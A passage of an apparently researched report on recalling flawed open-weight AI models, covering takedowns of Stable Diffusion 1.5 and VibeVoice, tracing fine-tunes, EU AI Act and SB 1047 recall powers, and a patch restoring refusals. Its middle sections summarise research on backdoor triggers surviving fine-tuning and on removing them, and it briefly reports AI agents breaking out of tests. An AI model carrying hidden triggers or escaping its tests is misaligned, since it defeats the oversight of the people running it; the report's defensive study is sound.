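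Users who found the model's address missing got little explanation. muhammad-mujtaba-ai, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, told users of one add-on that the model was gone and that they should use another. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, wanted to train a new fine-tune and mistook the error for a licence problem. One of the two replies sent the user back to the flawed model by recommending a repository "with the same content", and neither mentioned the abuse images.

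People who had stored the model locally may not have noticed the deletion, because a local copy keeps working. They have to learn about the flaw some other way.

### VibeVoice: ten days in public

Microsoft acted much faster than Runway. On 25 August 2025 it released VibeVoice, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers and can imitate a voice from a recording. The larger of its two models had about 7 billion weights. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) reported on 5 September that the company had removed the text-to-speech code because it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent".

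Others had copied both the code and the weights by the time the larger model was deleted, after ten or eleven days in public. *VibeVoice* (2025), a backup that a user published on the Python package site PyPI, dates the deletion to 4 September and contains the code from about two days earlier. The same user had saved the models. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* dates the deletion to 5 September and offers the larger model from a copy that someone had uploaded the day before.

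Microsoft first said, as quoted by the PyPI user, that it had disabled the repository until it was confident that misuse was "no longer possible". It could not have met that condition for copies on other people's computers, and the current wording on its page omits it. In 2026 the page still linked to the weights of the smaller text-to-speech model, which according to AEmotion Studio can imitate voices in the same way.

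The copies have since become easier to use. Two days after the deletion, the PyPI user announced plans for unofficial code to fine-tune the model. AEmotion Studio restored the code that Microsoft had removed and packaged the models for its own program, which shrinks the larger one to fit on cheaper graphics cards.

Some safeguards may have survived the copying. AEmotion Studio claims that three are built into the weights: an audible announcement that the speech comes from AI, an inaudible watermark, and a log of requests for detecting abuse. The first two could be, but the log cannot, because recording requests would need a server, and somebody who runs the model at home sends nothing to Microsoft.

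Microsoft's next speech model, released that December, limits users to a fixed set of voices. AEmotion Studio notes that Microsoft has not published the component needed to make new ones. Microsoft has not said that the trouble with VibeVoice was the reason. Leaving out a component before release restricts every copy of a model, whereas deleting the model later does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

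*Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, an anonymous news digest from Daily News, reports that Microsoft took down the Mage-Flow family of image models and that others still offered converted copies. The report is unconfirmed and gives no reason for the removal.

### Fine-tunes that Civitai removed

Thousands of users of Civitai, a hub for image models, shared fine-tunes that imitated real people, mostly female celebrities. People used these fine-tunes to make sexual images without their subjects' consent. In May 2025, Civitai announced a ban on such models under pressure from payment companies. It removed the fine-tunes, but the base models stayed available.

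Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 AI models of real people. A reporter used their list to trace more than 5,000 of these to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had begun organising on the chat service Discord before the ban and sped up once Civitai announced it. Civitai gave the original uploaders a short period before removing their models, and somebody wrote a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches.

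Advance notice that a downloadable model will be removed gives people time to save copies. A hub that wants a model gone therefore has a reason to remove it first and explain afterwards, although VibeVoice's users had saved copies even though they got no notice.

The archivists uploaded the models to Hugging Face under names like "LORA" or "Test model" so that a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. People who knew about a separate website could enter a model's old name, address or hash there and get a link to the copy. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment.

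The 5,000 are about a tenth of the known deletions, but more of the deleted models survive. The reporter counted only copies that he could match through the archive site, the archivists were still adding more, and some of the rest are certainly on private disks. Casual visitors who once found these models by searching Civitai by name now have to know about a separate index, and some presumably give up.

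### Finding the derivatives

A developer needs to identify the fine-tunes of a flawed base model before it can ask people to stop using them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face.

One example is the family of 147 models made up of IBM's Granite 3.1 and its descendants over five generations. The base model had 18 direct descendants: five fine-tunes and 13 quantised versions (copies that store each weight less precisely to save memory). Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. If IBM had contacted the makers of all 18, it would have missed the other 128 models unless the makers of those two passed the message on or IBM followed the records to later generations.

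Those records include a fine-tune in a family only if its uploader chooses to enter the parent's name in a field on its page. Only 67% of the models had a model card, the page that describes a model, and a child's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had cards that included a phrase such as "automatically generated". A recall notice would have to rely on the information most likely to be missing from the later generations.

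Longpre and colleagues also found that Hugging Face's data often omitted where a model came from. They paid trained annotators $25 an hour to fill in such details for 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which made up about 0.15% of the models on the hub but nearly half of all downloads. This is encouraging for a recall because a developer could check the most popular derivatives by hand and reach a good share of users, though doing so would do little about a dangerous fine-tune with a few hundred downloads.

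A record can also be wrong. Comfy-Org lists Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the parent of its copy of version 1.5, but according to DeepInfra's page, training started from version 1.2. If someone later discovered a flaw introduced in 1.4, anyone following Comfy-Org's record would wrongly count 1.5 and all its fine-tunes as affected.

Deleting a base model makes its fine-tunes harder to trace. Fine-tunes that name Runway's repository as their parent now point to an address that no longer exists, and newer ones may name any of the mirrors. Models from one family therefore appear to belong to several, and anyone compiling a recall list has to regroup them.

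File hashes solve part of the problem. A hub could hash every upload and block any that matches a withdrawn model, whatever the file is called. This would have caught Comfy-Org's exact copy and most likely many of the Civitai fine-tunes. But Comfy-Org also offers a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its weights in a shorter number format. That version works much the same but has a completely different hash, so a blocklist would miss it, like any fine-tune, unless someone added it separately. To find fine-tunes, the hub would have to compare the weights themselves, which takes far more computing.

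### Whether removal reduces use

The number of surviving copies is a poor measure of how many people use them, and a copy that nobody can run or knows about adds very little risk. *Bolo* (2026), a paper on making hub models easier to run, counted 2,250,578 models on Hugging Face. It tried to run models with above-average downloads using the hub's standard code, and many failed, often because supporting software was missing.

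The download figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 come closer to measuring use, but re-uploads can inflate them. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads only for models less than a year old, to reduce the effect of outdated software that repeatedly downloads old models nobody is using. Runway's original would have passed that age limit by late 2023. A re-upload counts as a new model, so if a programmer switched an automated process to the new address, its downloads would start to count. The two copies' 3.5% share may include a lot of this traffic.

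There is also some indirect evidence that obstacles to access matter. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the topics in 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face. Access and licensing made up 28% of the topics raised about general text models, more than any other kind of complaint, with many users waiting for permission to download Meta's Llama models. A deleted repository is also an obstacle, at least for people who do not know about the mirrors. But the study covers only people who posted, so it cannot show how many gave up.

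Kim notes that previous research on the model supply chain did not examine what happens when a developer withdraws a model that others depend on. The data to find out largely exist. Longpre and colleagues have released weekly download histories, and if these still cover Runway's repository, a researcher could compare Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an image model of similar age that stayed up. Let A₀ and A₁ be the weekly downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after the deletion, added up over Runway's repository and all the mirrors, and let C₀ and C₁ be the same figures for the other model. The effect of the deletion is then roughly

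(A₁ / A₀) ÷ (C₁ / C₀)

Suppose weekly downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 100,000 to 60,000, while those of the other model fell from 100,000 to 80,000. The ratio would be 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, which would suggest that the deletion had cut downloads by a quarter. The researcher would have to drop the one-year rule for both models, or the comparison would be biased in favor of the re-uploads.

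Hugging Face could make an even better estimate from its own logs, which presumably record how many people requested Runway's address after the deletion, got an error, and then downloaded one of the mirrors. The share who got the error but never downloaded a mirror would indicate fairly directly what proportion of people a removal deters, though some of them would have found the model on another site.

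New fine-tunes should be counted separately. Hugging Face records when each model appeared, so one could plot the number of new derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by month. A drop after August 2024 would not be enough to show that the deletion had an effect. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families on the hub grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so an ageing family tends to add fewer models anyway. One would need to check whether the number of new derivatives fell below what the family's earlier growth would lead one to expect, after correcting for derivatives that have no listed parent or have a mirror listed instead.

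VibeVoice offers another comparison, because Microsoft deleted the larger model's weights and left the smaller model's in place. If downloads of the larger model's mirrors held up as well as downloads of the smaller model from its official address, the deletion probably made little difference. But the larger model was public so briefly that almost all its earlier downloads came from launch excitement, which makes them an unreliable baseline. To measure the effect on commercial hosting, someone could check a fixed list of companies before and after the next withdrawal and record which still offer the model.

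None of these figures would measure harm directly. Thorn reported in November 2024 that fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular means of generating abuse images in the offender communities it studied, and asked hosts to remove the model and its derivatives. Hobbyists and informal groups had made most of those fine-tunes. Thorn had shared a draft in August, however, so its finding may describe the period before Runway's deletion. Repeating the survey now would show whether offenders have switched to other models, but not whether they did so because the old model became harder to get or because newer ones became better.

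## Whether fine-tunes inherit a base model's flaw, and whether a repair can reach them

Thorn asked hosts to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its fine-tunes. Removing the fine-tunes makes sense only if they inherited the base model's flaw, but further training might have preserved the flaw, removed it or added a new one. Researchers have tested this mostly on small language models, and the results depend heavily on the kind of flaw.

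### Flaws that survive fine-tuning

Swapping the fine-tuning data between base models is one way to find out whether a flaw comes from the base or from the data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each has its own instruction data, the examples that teach a model to follow requests. They fine-tuned each base on its own data and on the other's, repeated every run with three random seeds, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. For example, to test for anchoring, they asked a model what level of funding it would choose, with and without first asking whether it meant to allocate more than 74%. They used the gap between the two sets of answers to compute a score from −1 to 1.

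Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. Results from public fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B supported this finding. But the biases did not always appear in the base model. On one test of belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true), OLMo scored 0.00 before instruction training and 0.53 afterwards. The researchers think the base acquires a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. If so, a developer can't rule out bias in a model's fine-tunes by testing only the base.

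*One Leak Away* (2025) reports that fine-tunes also inherit their base model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it would normally refuse.

The most worrying evidence concerns hidden triggers. Someone who tampers with a model's training can make it misbehave only when a particular input appears, so that it passes ordinary tests. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers fine-tuned tampered models on thousands of clean examples, and the trigger still worked more than 90% of the time on one test of software agents and every time on another. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned for the unrelated task of sorting news articles. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one made from a clean base, so its accuracy would not have alerted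 its owner to the trigger.

The developer needs to withdraw a base model with a flaw of this kind, because otherwise people will keep making flawed fine-tunes from it. The existing fine-tunes are flawed too, so withdrawing the base is not enough. A host can shut them all down on the same day, while a developer that released open weights has to find them through incomplete records and persuade their owners to stop using them.

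### Flaws that fine-tuning removes or hides

Further training sometimes removes a trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a repair for people who suspect a model has a trigger but don't know what it is. The user plants a second, harmless trigger and trains the model to ignore it, hoping the unknown one will disappear as well.

In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, planting the second trigger alone erased about 56% of the original triggers. Others survived or grew weaker, and some began to set off the newly planted behaviour instead. When the original model had two to four hidden triggers, this step erased only about 36% of them. The follow-up training was much more effective, leaving the original trigger working less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Even then, traces of it remained in the model's middle layers, so the model may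 still partly detect a trigger that it no longer acts on.

An ordinary customer's fine-tuning includes no such procedure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that continued training on clean data may eventually remove triggers in some settings, but its experiments did not cover realistic safety training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence both that differences between base models can persist through later training and that later training can remove flaws. One base model was trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. After identical later training, it gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for an ordinary base model. But a third base model, trained on extra text about misbehaving AI, also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. The paper suggests that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier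 for later training to target.

Even if fine-tuning has removed a flaw, the developer should still withdraw the base model to protect people who use it directly or build on it later. Recalling fine-tunes that no longer have the flaw would only hurt their owners. However, it is difficult to tell whether fine-tuning has removed the flaw or only hidden it.

Fine-tuning commonly hides a base model's flaw because it often changes little in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's capabilities. The capabilities seem to have changed but remain underneath, and a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task can bring them back.

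*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec, a related model of the same design fine-tuned for cybersecurity, classify commands in the scripting language PowerShell. Both models reached decisions by broadly the same internal route. Fine-tuning had concentrated the work in fewer components near the end of that route and linked certain command words more closely to a decision to block. The study covers only one task and one pair of models, but its results fit Jain and colleagues' account.

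A fine-tune that refuses to discuss a dangerous subject may therefore still contain the knowledge.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by keeping the knowledge out of the base model. They filtered biology that could bear on weapons out of the training text, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents, and took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

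The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the target subject, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas people can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred.

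In a second test, more relevant to ordinary fine-tunes, the researchers fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to the filtered subject. The filtered models' knowledge of the subject did not change. In models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it, the suppression quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tuned one of those models on its own harmless documents could therefore restore a dangerous ability without knowing it.

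Even after filtering, the models could use dangerous information in the prompt, and no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. The models were also small and had not been trained as chatbots. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Casper and colleagues add that one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, and that nobody yet knows how well filtering works where harmful and useful skills overlap, as in hacking and computer security.

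Filtering also can't fix a flawed model that has already been released. A developer who discovers dangerous knowledge in a published base model would have to train a new one from scratch, and the old copies would still contain the knowledge. But filtering can make a recall less likely to be needed. The 10,000 steps in the test covered about 160,000 passages of text, far more than most customers use, so ordinary fine-tunes of a filtered base should lack the knowledge too.

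### Flaws that fine-tuning introduces

Fine-tuning can sometimes give a sound base model a new flaw even when every training example is good, so a host that screens the examples one at a time would find nothing to reject. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on behaviour that was right in one context, then testing them in another where the same behaviour was wrong. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. The Llama models already did fairly badly on physical safety and got worse by up to 6.3 percentage points.

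These experiments were designed to produce the effect. In more ordinary conditions, the average damage can be small. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that safety scores fell by an average of 2.58 points after fine-tuning with adapters and similar methods, which was not statistically significant, and that some models improved.

Individual fine-tunes can differ widely from an average like this. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers hundreds of small Qwen3, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 models, fine-tuned on harmless data in nine languages. Data with similar meaning affected safety differently depending on the language, and these effects were largely unrelated to changes in the models' general ability. An owner who checks only that a fine-tune performs its task well could easily miss a loss of safety.

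*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 saved versions of models made from two bases and two datasets. It reports that harmfulness scores differed between models that had the same data and settings but different random seeds. A provider that retrains a customer's fine-tune therefore has to test the new one for safety too.

When fine-tuning introduced the flaw, the provider or owner usually needs to withdraw only the flawed fine-tune, not the base or other fine-tunes of it. The exception is a base that makes bad fine-tunes unusually likely. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data in which researchers fine-tuned models to misbehave on one narrow task and measured how far the misbehaviour spread to others. On the hardest task, the spread rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned examples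 in the base's original training data increased, but it hardly changed on the easiest.

A developer could look for such a base by comparing families of fine-tunes. If 30 of 100 fine-tunes of one base had lost their safeguards, but only 5 of 100 fine-tunes of another had after training on similar data, the developer would have good reason to withdraw the first base even if the base itself passed every test.

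### What a host can repair

A host can often act before it knows which of these explanations is right, because it can apply a filter to every fine-tune it serves without changing any weights.

Where fine-tunes are adapters on a shared base, the host could also correct the base once. If P is the correction to one of the base's matrices, a customer's adapted matrix becomes

W + P + (α/r)BA

Every customer gets the correction without doing anything. But each adapter was fitted to the old W, so the host would have to check that the customers' models still worked.

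If the host has kept the training data, it can also retrain the fine-tunes on a sound base. That would fix an inherited flaw, but not one that came from the data.

An open developer can publish a filter alongside a model's weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can trivially switch it off. The developer can also publish a corrected base model, but this does not change existing fine-tunes. Their owners would have to retrain them on it, and many people who downloaded a fine-tune from a hub do not have its training data, so they need a patch that works on the fine-tune itself.

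### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi (2026) designed a patch of this kind in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They compute it once from a safety-trained base, and anyone can then add it to fine-tunes of that base without further training.

They start by giving the base thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. Just before the model begins each answer, they record the numbers passing through each of its layers. They average the records for the harmful prompts (μ_harm) and for the harmless ones (μ_benign), subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

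v = (μ_harm − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harm − μ_benign‖

This list of numbers, v, is the direction in which the layer's state moves when a request is harmful. For selected weight matrices W in that layer, the patch is

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The term vᵀW picks out the part of the matrix's output along v, and λ sets how much of it to add. With λ = 0.2, the setting for the small models, the patch adds a fifth of what the base would have produced in that direction. If the base's output along v is 10, the fine-tune's goes up by 2. This adds the base's reaction to harmful requests back to the fine-tune at reduced strength. The patch has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter, so users can load or remove it with standard software. For a small model, finding the directions takes a minute or two on one graphics processor.

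Han and Takahashi tried the patch on public fine-tunes from four families. These included models for programming, function calling and cybersecurity, and some whose makers had deliberately weakened their safeguards. The next table gives average scores out of 100 for the base models, the fine-tunes, and the patched fine-tunes. Higher is better in every column.

| Family and number of fine-tunes | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting requests for cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
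|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | 55.8 / 50.9 / 59.3 | 61.0 / 56.1 / 59.1 | 27.4 / 30.0 / 27.9 | 16.9 / 7.3 / 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | 64.0 / 64.7 / 68.2 | 62.3 / 60.1 / 69.0 | 46.4 / 26.3 / 24.4 | 31.2 / 22.0 / 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | 64.6 / 66.0 / 67.2 | 74.9 / 66.6 / 70.5 | 35.1 / 31.3 / 26.9 | 36.5 / 23.1 / 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | 55.0 / 52.7 / 58.3 | 66.5 / 66.6 / 69.6 | 44.6 / 41.1 / 33.5 | 51.4 / 43.0 / 40.5 |

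The patch raised both safety scores in all four families, and resistance to harmful requests rose above the base model's level. But the patched models also refused more harmless requests. In the largest family, acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6 points and general ability by 2.5, which cancelled out the safety gains in the overall average. The smaller models lost little or no ability, though this is weak evidence for the 1B Llama family, whose base model scored only 16.9 on ability. The patch restored little of the ability lost during fine-tuning in any of the families.

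The averages also hide the fact that three of the eight small Llama models did worse overall with the patch, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. For one of them, computing the patch from a different set of harmless prompts turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. A developer could make such adjustments for a few important fine-tunes, but doing so for thousands would be impractical.

The fine-tunes had lost little safety on average to begin with. The eight models counted as fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B include the raw model from before its instruction training, which is not really a fine-tune. That model and one other account for about four-fifths of the safety points the family lost.

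An older method, RESTA, matched the patch's overall gain on the small Llama models. It raised resistance to harmful requests by 5.9 points, compared with the patch's 8.5, but made the models slightly more likely to accept harmless ones. Another older method, SafetyLock, lowered the overall score.

These figures are all rough. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed only 22.4% of the time. Using a single judge instead could turn some of the measured safety gains into losses. The test prompts came from the same collections as the prompts used to compute the patch, and nobody tested the patched models with prompts designed to defeat the patch. Han and Takahashi treat the numbers as showing the direction of the effect, not its exact size.

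A more basic limitation for a recall is that the patch can only copy a reaction the base model already has. It suits fine-tunes that have lost safeguards their base still has. If the base is flawed, the developer would first have to correct it and then compute a patch from the corrected version, which the researchers did not test.

Distribution could also be slow. Someone could reverse the patch to weaken a model's refusals, so Han and Takahashi plan to review their patches for misuse and then release them in stages. In an emergency, these precautions would delay the repair for everyone.

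### Who would install a patch

We lack direct figures on how quickly users of open models move to corrected versions. The nearest evidence is how often they change models at all. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) followed 323 GitHub projects that use open models through 4,988 releases. They found a model change in 406 (14%) of the 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases they compared. Changes to ordinary software libraries were three times as common.

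At that rate, about 54% of projects would go through four releases without changing a model. A repair would probably take even longer to reach projects than this suggests, because developers mostly kept their old models and added new ones, mainly to give their software new functions. A project could install the corrected model for a new feature and leave the flawed one running in an old feature.

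The study records routine maintenance, and people might well update faster after a public warning about a dangerous flaw. But open-weight users feel less pressure than the hosted customers in Kim's data, because their models keep working if they do nothing. Some will also refuse the patch, as Seger and colleagues warned.

A developer could correct a model for some users without asking them to do anything, by replacing the files at the model's usual address. Software that downloads the model afresh would get the corrected version, as would anyone who loads an adapter with that base. Saved copies and full fine-tunes would not change. Counts of model changes in public code would probably miss these replacements, so they may understate how far a correction would spread.

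### When only withdrawal is left

A patch is most useful for restoring safeguards that fine-tuning has weakened by accident. The owner of a customer-service model has no reason to want it to help with fraud, and can check that the model still answers ordinary questions after the patch is applied. A host could apply the same patch to its customers' models and keep a filter in place while testing them.

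Biases inherited from the base model are harder to repair. The Safety Direction Adapter works on refusals, so it doesn't address the bias in a bank's model that is swayed by irrelevant numbers. Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest that new fine-tuning data would not reliably help either. The bank can check the model's decisions or rebuild on another base. If the errors are small, it may reasonably do neither, and a forced withdrawal would be excessive.

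Whether to keep using a fine-tune that may have a hidden trigger depends largely on what the model is allowed to do. The repair that Huang and colleagues tested removed most triggers, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that it is gone. That uncertainty may be tolerable in a model that sorts news articles, but withdrawing an agent that can transfer money is safer unless the owner can rebuild it on a clean base.

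Hosted and open-weight fine-tunes differ most when the flaw is dangerous knowledge. A host can filter answers and refuse training jobs that might bring the knowledge back, although both measures are imperfect. A patch that teaches a downloaded model to refuse changes it only superficially, and the owner can remove it. The developer would therefore have to withdraw the base and every fine-tune that kept the knowledge, as far as it could. It would have to do the same for fine-tunes whose makers deliberately gave them a harmful ability, since those owners would never install the patch.

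## Who could be ordered to recall a model and its fine-tunes

A government could order an unwilling developer to recall a flawed model, or order the unwilling owner of a downloaded fine-tune to give it up. The developer could also rely on a contract to make the owner comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request the recall of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that included a shutdown duty, but the governor vetoed it.

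### The Commission's power to seek a recall

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall separately. Withdrawal covers measures meant to keep a system that is already in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall covers any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to its provider, its removal from service or an end to its use. Runway did something close to a withdrawal when it deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. A recall would also have had to address the copies people were already using.

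The definition covers measures "aiming" at a result, so a developer might satisfy it by deleting its own copy, publishing a warning and asking every known user to stop, even if most copies kept running. It also covers only systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist running a fine-tune at home.

Both definitions refer to AI systems, such as a finished contract summariser, but *Article 93* gives the European Commission power over the general-purpose models inside them. The Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Act does not define the recall of a model, so the Commission or a court would presumably adapt the definition for systems.

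The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a recall request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can accept binding promises to reduce a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models) instead of taking further action. But the dialogue is optional, and Article 93 does not expressly require the Commission to evaluate a model before requesting a recall, so on paper it could act quickly.

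The European Commission can use these powers from 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's obligations. Until then, the Commission would have a weaker basis for ordering the recall of an older model, such as GPT-4o or Llama 3.3, for a breach.

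The Commission does not appear to have requested a recall. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

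The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken out of tests during the summer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, though a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". Those proceedings would concern testing inside the companies, so they would reveal little about how the Commission would handle a flawed model already in customers' products.

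### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Commission can send an Article 93 request only to a provider. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. The Act does not specify when modifying someone else's model makes a company a provider, so it is unclear whether a company that publishes a fine-tune qualifies.

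The Commission's guidelines set a high bar. A fine-tuner becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the computing used for the modification must be more than a third of the computing used to train the original:

C_modification > C_original / 3

If the fine-tuner does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a base model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models.

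Ordinary fine-tunes use far less compute than this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data, so someone fine-tuning all the weights of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach it. The training job in OpenAI's 2023 price example processed 300,000 tokens. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that fine-tuners become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

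Compute is a poor measure of danger. Harmful fine-tuning can take so little compute that a fine-tune with its safeguards removed could fall millions of times below the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the fine-tune's maker had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, because the one-third test is only indicative. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

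With a hosted fine-tune, the customer supplies the data but the provider runs the training. A footnote in the guidelines leaves the Commission to decide case by case whether the customer or the provider modified the model. The footnote suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which points to the provider because it holds them. The guidelines also treat later development by the original provider as part of the same model. If the Commission regarded a hosted fine-tune as the provider's own modification, a request to recall the base model could also cover the fine-tune.

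### What a request to the original developer would reach

A developer that hosts fine-tunes can stop every one on its own servers, but it may not be able to stop those its partners host. If the Commission asked OpenAI to recall GPT-4o, Microsoft's customers might keep their fine-tunes unless OpenAI's contract required Microsoft to act too. Because the Act concerns the EU market, OpenAI could also keep serving the model elsewhere.

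Open-weight developers are not exempt from recall requests. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU, unless the model has systemic risk. A recall could be harder without a representative, because a small developer in Singapore, for instance, might have no staff or office in the EU to answer the Commission. Even a cooperative developer could do little more than delete its own copy and warn people.

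Storing other people's models does not by itself make a model hub a provider. In one of the guidelines' examples, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains the model's provider. The Commission therefore could not use Article 93 to make Hugging Face remove the re-uploads. It also could not use the article against most makers of public fine-tunes, because they are not providers either.

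Under the Act, national authorities can also order the provider of an AI system to withdraw or recall it if it breaks the rules. A business that sells a product built on a fine-tune may be such a provider, but authorities would have to act against each product separately.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, subject to tests of purpose and safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers using such a system as well as supplying it. A company that made these images with a downloaded fine-tune could therefore break the law even if the base model's developer no longer existed.

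The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also questioned Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about "nudification" apps under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission might put similar pressure on a model hub, but this would help only where a fine-tune produced illegal material. It would not help with a model that is dangerous because it gets dates wrong in patient summaries.

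### California's full shutdown

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the model's training, a "covered model controlled by a developer", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer".

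The words "controlled by a developer" addressed the main objection from open-weight developers. An early version referred to shutting down all copies and derivatives without clearly limiting this to those the developer held. Critics said that a developer who published a model's weights could not promise to shut down every copy. By July 2024, the law firm Orrick (2024) was describing a version that let officials, in special cases, seek the shutdown or deletion of derivatives, but only those "controlled by developers". The final text would have required a developer to be able to shut down its own copies of an open model, but not the copies other people had downloaded.

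Open-weight developers also feared liability for what other people did with their models. The final bill treated anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model as a developer in their own right. For a base model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the compute threshold is 30% of the original compute, close to the Commission's later threshold of a third. The bill also excluded harm that the original developer's work had not caused or materially enabled.

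Even after these changes, the original developer still had to consider fine-tunes it could not control. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces a duty to take reasonable care, before release, to stop both the model and its derivatives from causing "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. The developer also could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. For someone publishing weights, this was probably more demanding than the shutdown duty, because anyone might fine-tune the safeguards away.

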